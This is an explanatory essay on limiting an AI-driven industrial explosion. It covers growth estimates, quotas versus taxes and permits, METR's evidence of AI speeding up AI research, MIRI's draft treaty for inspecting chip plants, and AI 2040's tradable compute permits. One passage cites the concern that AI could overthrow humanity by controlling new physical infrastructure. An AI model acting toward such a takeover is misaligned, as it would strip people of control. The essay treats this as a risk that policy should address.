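# Slowing an AI-driven industrial explosion: limits on chips, power plants, environmental permits and space resources

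## How AI could speed up physical industry, and where growth could be limited

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, self-sustaining growth in physical production. It would begin once AI and robots could do the work that people now do in mines, in factories and on building sites. Today the supply of workers limits growth, because companies can buy more machines but still need people to run them. Robots that could staff factories would remove that limit, provided factories could also make the robots. Output would then be used to expand production capacity, and the doubling time of physical production could fall from decades to about a year.

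No fully automated industrial economy exists yet, but one would still need chips, electricity, metals, land and permission to build, and governments already know something about restricting these. How much each restriction would slow an industrial explosion depends on how the growth works.

### Three feedback loops in AI progress

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) breaks this idea into three feedback loops. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI.)

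In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. One turn takes about three months if it involves training a new leading model, and less if it involves fine-tuning an existing one. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories make better chips. One turn takes many months, because chipmakers have to fit the new technology into their plants and then make a stock of chips with it. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories (fabs) and run the mines and transport that supply them. More fabs provide more computing power (compute) for AI, and better AI designs better robots.

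Chip production has the longest delays because a fab takes years to build, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as training ends. Chip production is also the hardest to automate because it ranges from mining to precision assembly, much of the work is physical, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. Forethought therefore expects AI to speed up software first, then chip technology, and chip production last.

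A feedback loop keeps accelerating progress only if doubling the effort that goes in more than doubles what comes out. Otherwise, automation speeds up progress temporarily, and then progress slows. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop accelerates by itself, compared with about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. The chip production estimate is higher because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and improvements in the robots would increase output further. With all three loops running, the chance of acceleration is about 90%. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

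A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress driven by software alone. An industrial intelligence explosion, which Forethought calls "full-stack", is the phase in which AI also advances through more fabs, power plants and robots. Limits on construction directly affect only the industrial kind.

### From AI-directed workers to factories that build factories

Chip fabs are part of a much larger industry that might become able to build copies of itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide that process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note.

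At first people still do the physical work, and AI directs them. Workers might wear phones or cameras so that AI can follow each task, advise them in real time and reorganise whole factories around what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: about twofold from workers performing closer to today's best, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Together these would raise physical output to roughly ten times today's level. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work. It requires no advance in robotics, so a rule aimed only at robots would not cover it.

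In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories would replicate as a whole, rather than each robot copying itself, by making the parts for the machines that make the parts. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time at about a year, using two crude methods. One compares what US manufacturing produced in 2022 with the value of its buildings and machines. The ratio is about a half, which suggests a doubling every two years, and better management by AI would shorten that. The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The expense of building new factories quickly stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to a year or less. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

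The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble structures almost atom by atom, and doubling times fall to weeks or days. The evidence for such speeds comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but it is weak evidence about machines that would also have to make power stations.

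The industrial explosion would start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly at first. Records of office work are plentiful, but data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas Davidson and Hadshar guess that the doubling time for robots would be one to four years.

### Binder's input-output estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates a similar speed using a more careful method. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder then estimates how fast the US economy could grow if robots replaced workers, production methods stayed as they were in 2017 and there was no other new technology.

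The data come from input-output tables, a tool the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Every five years the US Census Bureau surveys what businesses buy from one another, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into a grid. The latest detailed grid, for 2017, covers 402 industries. For aluminium smelting, it might show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds, from machine tools to chip factories.

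Binder sets out the calculation in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses 398 sectors. Everything the economy makes in a year has to go somewhere:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c

Here x is the output of every sector, Ax the materials that production uses up, and Dx the replacement of worn-out capital. B is the stock of buildings and machines needed per unit of yearly output, so gBx is the investment required for growth at rate g. People consume c. If c is zero, John von Neumann's mathematics gives the fastest rate at which all sectors can grow together.

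Suppose, using invented figures, that a one-sector economy produces 100 units a year and uses 50 of them as materials and 8 for repairs and replacement. The remaining 42 can go into new plant. If producing 100 units a year requires 70 units of plant, those 42 units add 60% to capacity in a year, and the economy doubles in a little over a year.

The results from the real tables are similar. With free labour and today's factory hours, the growth rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. When Binder includes the cost of replacing workers, at $30,000 per robot body plus the data centres that control it, doubling takes 1.2 years, or 0.88 years if factories run round the clock. The present economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment.

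Consumption and energy constraints would both lengthen the doubling time. An economy that consumed half its output and reinvested the rest would double every 20 months, as would the supply of goods to its people. Metals matter little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Energy is a bigger constraint, because growth to about four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal at that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double. With projected 2030 costs, the technical series implies about a year and a half. In the LessWrong discussion of the series, Binder conceded that the four hours of battery storage assumed in its solar case was too little.

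Such growth would also require a different mix of production. Construction and machinery make up about 6% of output today and would have to make up more than a third. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years for its first doubling and two for the next, because it is already large and expensive to expand. Machine tools would also run short. These bottlenecks would slow growth in the early years even without government limits.

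One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder uses the tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, but assumes the automation and says that current AI is not close to achieving it.

### Reasons to want slower growth

Growth of this kind could do enormous good. Binder estimates that a little over ten times today's physical output would give everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American. The worry is how fast the growth could happen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human thinking and political schedules stay at their usual speed. They illustrate this by imagining the last century happening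 ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

Physical growth brings dangers of its own. A world economy that could build a thousand times more warheads would make nuclear war far more destructive. States that reinvest more, or care less about environmental rules, might outgrow democracies. If energy use grew far enough, its waste heat would warm the planet. Binder adds that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that rulers who don't need taxpayers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them. Davidson and Hadshar warn that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster construction would bring that danger closer.

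MacAskill and Moorhouse want decision-makers to have more time to react, and they describe three ways to provide it. First, a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, could build a lead large enough to let it slow down during the fastest period. It might keep that lead by agreement if it could credibly promise to share power and wealth with the countries behind it. Second, governments could adopt rules that make sense anyway, such as compulsory safety testing before an AI system's release, and accept the delay as a side effect. These rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would favour whoever ignored them. Third, the intelligence explosion could start earlier. If developers use up the easy software improvements now, fewer remain for the critical period, and the change spreads over more years.

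Building a lead and starting early are awkward ways to slow down because both mean going faster now, and they fail badly if the later restraint never comes. The three routes also concern AI development more than industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose restrictions on grabbing resources in space, but not a cap on fabs or factories.

### Taxes, quotas, permits and moratoria

Governments have four basic tools for limiting a physical activity. A tax adds a charge to each unit, and buyers decide how many they still want. A quota, or cap, is a legal limit on how much anyone may produce, build or use. A permit is official approval for a particular project, which an authority can grant, refuse or delay. A moratorium is a temporary ban on starting an activity. Governments can also combine these tools. Under cap-and-trade, for example, a government divides a total limit into permits that holders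 may buy and sell.

If an industry has 1,000 automated factories and the number doubles every year, it will have 32,000 after five years. With a quota of 100 new factories a year, it would have 1,500. The table compares the quota case with the same 1,000 factories under other conditions, using Binder's doubling times where they apply.

| Condition | Factories after five years |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 32,000 |
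| One-year moratorium, then doubling every year | 16,000 |
| Half of output consumed (doubling every 20 months) | 8,000 |
| No fossil fuels (taken as doubling every two years) | about 5,700 |
| Robots and computing ten times dearer (doubling every 2.1 years) | about 5,200 |
| Quota of 100 new factories a year | 1,500 |

Growth stays exponential in every case in the table except the quota, so the gap between the economy under the quota and the others keeps widening. After ten years, the economy with very expensive robots has about 27,000 factories, and the one under the quota has 2,000.

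In Binder's technical figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's factory hours, and from 0.88 to 1.5 years with round-the-clock staffing. Over five years, this cuts final output by about two-thirds or more. Binder's essay is therefore too strong in saying that even a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly, though growth would still be explosive by any historical standard.

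This suggests, though Binder does not say so, that a tax may fail to slow growth where a quota on an essential input would succeed, because a quota limits the quantity whatever buyers are willing to pay. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. If a tax raises its price to $300,000, it still pays for itself in about 14 months, which is an excellent investment. A real tenfold rise in production cost would also use up ten times the steel and labour, whereas a tax only transfers money. If the government or its contractors reinvest the revenue, physical growth may slow even less. A high enough tax would suppress demand, but officials would have to guess the right level in advance and keep raising it as robots became cheaper and more useful.

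The inference depends on the capped inputs being essential. In Binder's fast-growing economy, robots and data centres account for only about 2% of output, so making them more expensive does limited damage. Capping them could do much more if the other 98% of output cannot be produced without them. Critics in the LessWrong discussion suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck even without legal limits. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital, and that investors could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production. A quota would prevent that expansion, but investors could still look for substitutes, and one commenter asked whether older types of chip, which are easier to make in bulk, might do. Better software would also loosen the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that efficiency gains cut the cost of running AI at a given level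 of ability roughly tenfold a year, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more AI workers.

A quota also needs verification, a way for the parties to check that everyone complies. Without verification or enough members, the restricted activity can move to places where the limit does not apply, which is called leakage. A holdout, a country that stays outside the agreement and gains from the restraint of others, could keep doubling its industry. For this reason, Binder doubts that restraint would last.

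Permits work through time. In the technical series, a two-year wait between committing materials to a building and using it cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, so that doubling takes 17 months where it took under 11. Delay bites harder as the underlying technology improves. In the third part of the series Binder redesigns production around cheap robots and gets doubling times of four to eight months, on the assumption that all regulatory and administrative time disappears. Binder's simplified model shows what happens if it does not. If capital produces new capital at rate a, and each unit waits L years before it can be used, growth settles at the rate g that satisfies

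g = a × e^(−gL)

If machine productivity (a) is 2 and builders don't have to wait, the economy doubles about every four months. With a two-year wait, it doubles every 14 months, and doubling every machine's productivity would shorten that only to about ten months. A slow permit office could therefore reduce growth in a very advanced economy more than a tenfold rise in robot prices would in an ordinary automated one, at least while the office had the power to make builders wait.

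### Software may move first

The main weakness of every limit on physical industry is that a software intelligence explosion may come before the limit matters. Developers can improve algorithms without new chip factories and train the next model on chips they already own. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits.

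The best current evidence on this loop comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside the AI developer Anthropic and concluded, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

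According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is the most awkward finding for anyone who hopes to slow AI through chip supply. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the evidence has gaps, because the estimated speedup drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, much of the data concerns tasks with clear right answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. A doubled pace is also not yet an explosion, and it is as consistent with a weak loop that gives a single burst of speed as with a loop that will keep accelerating.

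METR also did not observe what happens when compute stops growing. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as for training, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a software loop to run until it meets compute constraints. An early chip quota could therefore make the loop meet those constraints sooner. A quota imposed after a software explosion would be too late to prevent it, and the governments enforcing it might face rivals with far better AI to help them find substitutes. Those governments could still regulate factory construction, because even a vastly more capable AI would have to wait for its first factories to be built.

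## The MIRI draft treaty: inspecting every advanced chip plant

A quota on chips would slow AI only if outsiders could check what every chip plant makes. The most detailed plan for such checks comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI. Its governance team published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

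The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all mental work, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. It isn't meant to slow factories, and it expressly allows industrial automation and robotics for specific tasks. It matters for an industrial explosion because it might prevent the AI that could replace all workers, and because its inspectors could also enforce a chip limit that governments had adopted for another reason.

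### Why chip plants make a good target

The idea is more than a decade old. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asked how governments might delay whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power and therefore ever better chips, which only a few very expensive fabs could make. Regulating fabs globally could therefore delay the technology. Gwern later discovered that Anthony Berglas, another early writer on AI risk, had already proposed banning the production of faster computers. Berglas has since decided that a ban would not work.

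Gwern's main evidence was the cost of chip plants, which rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. As the cost rose, companies dropped out: twenty manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre technology, but only five could make the much finer 20- and 22-nanometre chips. A regulated industry might try to escape regulation by spreading production over many small plants. Gwern argued that this would make chips more expensive and progress slower, which is what the regulator wanted.

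The essay also describes the 2011 floods in Thailand, which hit about a quarter of the world's hard drive production. Backblaze, a data storage company, waited two years for storage prices to return to their earlier level, and the industry never made up the lost progress. Drive makers were merging at the time, which probably kept prices high too, so this is only modest evidence that a gap in production causes a lasting delay.

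AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues (2025), and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. Those plants need EUV machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and two or three companies dominate that market. China is developing its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips, so inspectors would have more plants to visit in future.

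### What the treaty monitors, caps and bans

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Under Article VI, it would monitor every plant that makes, or might be able to make, AI chips, and track each new chip through testing, packaging and assembly to a registered data centre. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. A plant that passed inspection could make as many AI chips as its customers wanted.

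Article VI allows the Council to "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", with room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The aim is to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and building superintelligence before anyone could react. The draft doesn't specify a limit, and because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block one.

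Article V covers chips that already exist. Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing AI models.

The threshold of 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10^22 operations, and runs above 10^24 would be banned. At a realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper one in two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in less than three hours.

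Article VIII restricts research on better ways to make AI chips and on faster or more efficient designs. Officials would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. One reason for the restriction is that more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could also allow production outside the plants that inspectors know about. The version of *Article VIII* on the proposal's companion website is broader, covering all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, but its clauses on chips are the same.

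| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Inspection and tracking, with an optional annual cap |
| Selling AI chips to another member | Tracking, with approval as the normal outcome |
| Selling chipmaking equipment to another member | Only if the Executive Council agrees |
| Selling either to a non-member | Refusal as the normal outcome |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility |
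| Research on better AI chips | Monitoring or a ban |
| Training above 10^24 operations | Ban, with possible exemptions for safe uses |
| Industrial automation for specific tasks | No restriction |

The draft would therefore restrict two of the feedback loops that could speed up AI, better software and better chips. It would not restrict the third, building more fabs, unless the Council used its power to set a cap.

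Such a cap could be effective because AI chips usually last only a few years. If, to use invented numbers, the world were allowed to make five million chips a year and each lasted four years, the stock would level off at 20 million, however many robots were available to build more fabs. The cap would need to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, though, because manufacturers could otherwise make each chip more powerful. The treaty already measures clusters in H100 equivalents, which would be a suitable unit.

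### How inspectors would check a fab

Article VI leaves the methods of inspection to an annex that does not yet exist, but other studies describe how inspections might work. Each fab would first declare what it makes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry to which manufacturers would report their production volumes, chip specifications and where the chips go.

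Inspectors would then visit to verify the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI study by Scher and Thiergart (2024), lists such checks for fabs, including whether a plant has the capacity its owner claims and whether it is making or distributing chips without permission. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and stock audits.

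Governments would also have to look for undeclared plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new construction and restricting access to essential equipment. Fabs are hard to hide. One Intel plant that Gwern describes has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms, and another fab draws about 60 megawatts of power. Because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, inspectors could compare its deliveries with the machines they find in declared fabs. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment could probably prevent secret production for years, unless someone found another way to make advanced chips, perhaps with the help of very capable AI.

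The next step is to count the output. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require chipmakers to record every batch of wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Inspectors would compare the log with the factory's output and shipping data. They would also have to account for rejects, because a chip that the manufacturer called defective might work. The MIRI draft therefore treats broken AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Inspectors should find it easier to tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same plant, because today's AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for the mathematics that AI uses.

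After a chip leaves the fab, a unique identifier would link it to a record of its owner and location. Under the MIRI draft, a country would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. The country would also update its register of large clusters at least every 90 days.

A cap is harder to verify than a complete shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* points out that satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab has closed. But they cannot show whether a working fab made five million chips or six million, so inspectors need regular access to the plant and its records.

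If one government suspected another of cheating, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. To help compensate, the draft protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum and lets both countries use their own intelligence agencies. These measures might expose a large secret project, but neither country would have a guaranteed right to inspect a suspected site.

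### What is feasible now

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that physical inspections could start immediately if governments admitted the inspectors. They counted fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced chips, so new production would be fairly easy to track.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 AI chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their plan allows two years to register the smallest clusters the treaty covers. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for many illegal clusters.

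Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for visits, but they require new technology. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expected a secure version to take at least two years. By late 2025 MIRI's team had seen no significant progress and expected a secure version to take another two to five years, but thought that adding security devices to chips inspectors were already tracking might take only one or two.

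Verifying what a chip is computing is even harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that countries could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

This favours limits on production over limits on use, because inspectors must know what the chips are doing to enforce a training limit. A cap on new chips requires them only to count what leaves a small number of plants and keep critical equipment away from undeclared ones, which they could do with cameras, records and visits.

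Better software would still weaken a cap, as well as the training limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in less than a month.

The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is much harder to police than a factory. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. A small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might still escape notice.

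AI may now be doing too much AI research for MIRI's plan to work. The plan is based on the view that the AI models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already contributes a good deal to this research, so a treaty signed now would probably need those stricter controls.

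### Production quotas in the Compute Pause Button

The Compute Pause Button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes many of the same inspections, but it makes production quotas a standard tool, whereas MIRI's team treats a cap as optional. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, limit how many the world may make, and divide the total among the producing countries. Each country would then license its own manufacturers.

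One model for this is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. Another is OPEC, whose member countries coordinate their oil output. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota or falsified its records could be fined, lose its licence, or be cut off from lithography machines and design software. Losing access to lithography machines would probably be the most serious penalty, because no other company could replace ASML as a supplier.

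MIRI's team wants its cap to ensure that a country leaving the treaty would need a long time to build superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues want their quotas to slow the growth of computing power while regulators catch up, and would adjust them as risks and demand change. That makes their plan better suited to slowing an industrial explosion.

The quota proposal is also less developed, with no number of chips and no formula for dividing them between countries. The suggested quota-setters are the United States, the EU's members, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If China stayed out, it could keep building fabs while the others held back. Quotas would also raise the price of AI chips. Manufacturers might welcome that, but it would increase the reward for secretly making more.

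### Penalties for violations

Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of breaking the rules would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII would let any member act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, without waiting for the Council. The member would normally begin with steps such as trade restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, use military force against the hardware. These powers could be used against non-members too, and members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action.

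The draft's enforcement provisions are a poor fit for a country that only makes too many chips. Exceeding a production cap would violate Article VI, but the draft reserves force for stopping superintelligence, and a country might want more chips only to run factory robots. The Council could impose milder penalties, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. A limit meant to slow industry would need penalties that governments could realistically impose, such as cutting off the supply of chipmaking equipment.

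The treaty would also be hard to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even so, according to the commentary, such barriers might fail, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

### Chips compared with uranium

Both proposals borrow from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so inspecting a few dozen chip plants should be manageable. Gwern was encouraged that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people expected in the 1940s, and concluded that governments can control the most advanced technologies more easily than simple ones.

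One objection is that chips have many ordinary uses, while few people need enriched uranium. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and useful to many kinds of civilian business. They are also hard to find once lost or stolen. Scher and Thiergart note that, from a distance, the chips look much like other computer hardware and have no distinctive physical properties to identify them.

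MIRI's answer is to concentrate on large clusters. People could own a few powerful chips without supervision, members could trade phone and laptop chips freely among themselves, and companies could still offer existing AI services. This seems a good defence of inspections, which would have little effect on ordinary users, but a weaker one of a production cap, which would make every service that relies on AI chips more expensive. Gwern conceded that limiting fabs would raise the price of computing and hurt poorer countries, and that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

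In some ways, though, chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but none can make the most advanced chips without equipment from abroad. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, while a country's stock of AI chips would shrink within a few years if it lost its supply. These advantages would fade if more countries learned to make the equipment.

### Would the United States and China sign?

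Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Both would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Other countries might object to a treaty that gave these two so much power.

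Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join. Its government depends on economic growth for support, its chip companies would be rich enough to defend themselves, and the government tends to see international agreements as favouring the West. Gwern expected some of these attitudes to soften by 2040. The concern about growth seems most likely to last, and it applies to the United States too.

Taiwan also complicates the treaty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China regards it as part of its territory. MIRI's team suggests copying an existing arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear weapons treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency.

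Since neither country is ready for the full treaty, MIRI proposes starting with emergency hotlines, confidential disclosures about data centres and advance notice of large training runs. It hopes leaders will come to see superintelligence as a deadly threat to everyone, including whoever builds it. Both countries would then have a strong reason to comply.

That reasoning does not apply to ordinary industrial growth, where a country that cheated successfully would pull ahead of its rivals. Each side would therefore have more reason to cheat on a treaty meant to slow industry, and would want stronger guarantees that the other was complying. At a minimum, each would probably insist on a right to inspect the other's plants, with no veto.

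## AI 2040 Plan A: tradable limits on computing power

MIRI's treaty would halt the development of more powerful AI and might freeze chip production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to let both continue at an agreed speed. The group's plan, *AI 2040* (2026), is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal signed in the late 2020s delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

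Plan A also covers robots and factories, which MIRI's draft does not. Plan A predicts that AI will make economies grow so fast that the growth itself could start an arms race, so it proposes that the two governments limit that growth too.

### How the deal would work

In the scenario, the US government decides that AI is advancing too fast but fears that China would overtake it during a pause, so it offers China joint rules. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but isn't listed as an author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its leaders would have similar worries about losing control of AI, and because an enforced tie would suit China, which is behind.

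The two governments would first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply new ones only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check that they complied. The governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and they could use sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of the chips already in use. Owners would move their chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors could inspect.

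Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with their own government and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Those that trained AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, cryptographic software would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. Until then, the plan would rely on cruder off switches.

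Plan A would let the United States and China each shut down the other's declared chips without its consent. This is a much stronger penalty than anything in MIRI's draft, which would let each country veto a finding against itself. But a shutdown could stop a large part of an automated economy, and the target could retaliate within minutes. The threat might deter a serious breach, but it would be hard to use against a country that had gone 5% over its quota.

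The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others see the results, with no global regulator. If governments disagreed about a training method, they would bargain until every country banned whatever most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered unsafe. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this amounts to a transparency scheme that shows governments what their rivals are doing and leaves them to threaten one another. The objection is weaker against the limits on growth, because governments would have to agree on the level of a cap in advance.

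### Trading permits for computing power

In an automated economy, AI models do the office work and control the robots, and both jobs need chips. A country that can't obtain more chips can't add more AI workers, however many factories it builds. Kokotajlo's team would use this dependence on chips to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Governments would set a yearly limit on total computing power and, as Buteau explains in a commentary on the plan, auction permits to use it. The proceeds would pay for a "citizen's dividend", a regular income for everyone.

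Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has 10 million AI chips, of which the United States has seven million and China three million. The two governments agree to let the total double to 20 million next year. Dividing the permits in proportion to existing chips would give the United States 14 million and China six million, while dividing them by population would give the United States about four million and China 16 million. Any real negotiation would have to settle how to divide the permits, and neither of these rules would be acceptable to both sides.

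Suppose they choose existing chips, and the US government auctions its 14 million permits at $30,000 each. An advertising company buys three million of them, then changes its plans and expects to earn only $20,000 from each chip. A robot manufacturer could earn $50,000 from each. If the manufacturer buys the three million permits at $30,000, it gains $60 billion, and the advertiser is $30 billion better off than if it had used them. The trade changes who uses the computing power, but the country still runs 14 million chips because the cap sets the total.

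The scenario has a similar cap on robots. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, and permits cost around $200,000 per robot. That is several times the likely price of the robot. Even so, if the permit lasts as long as the machine, a $30,000 robot doing round-the-clock work worth $30 an hour would pay for both in less than 11 months. This quick payback supports the earlier argument for quotas over taxes. Anyone who could run an unregistered robot would save about $200,000 by avoiding the permit.

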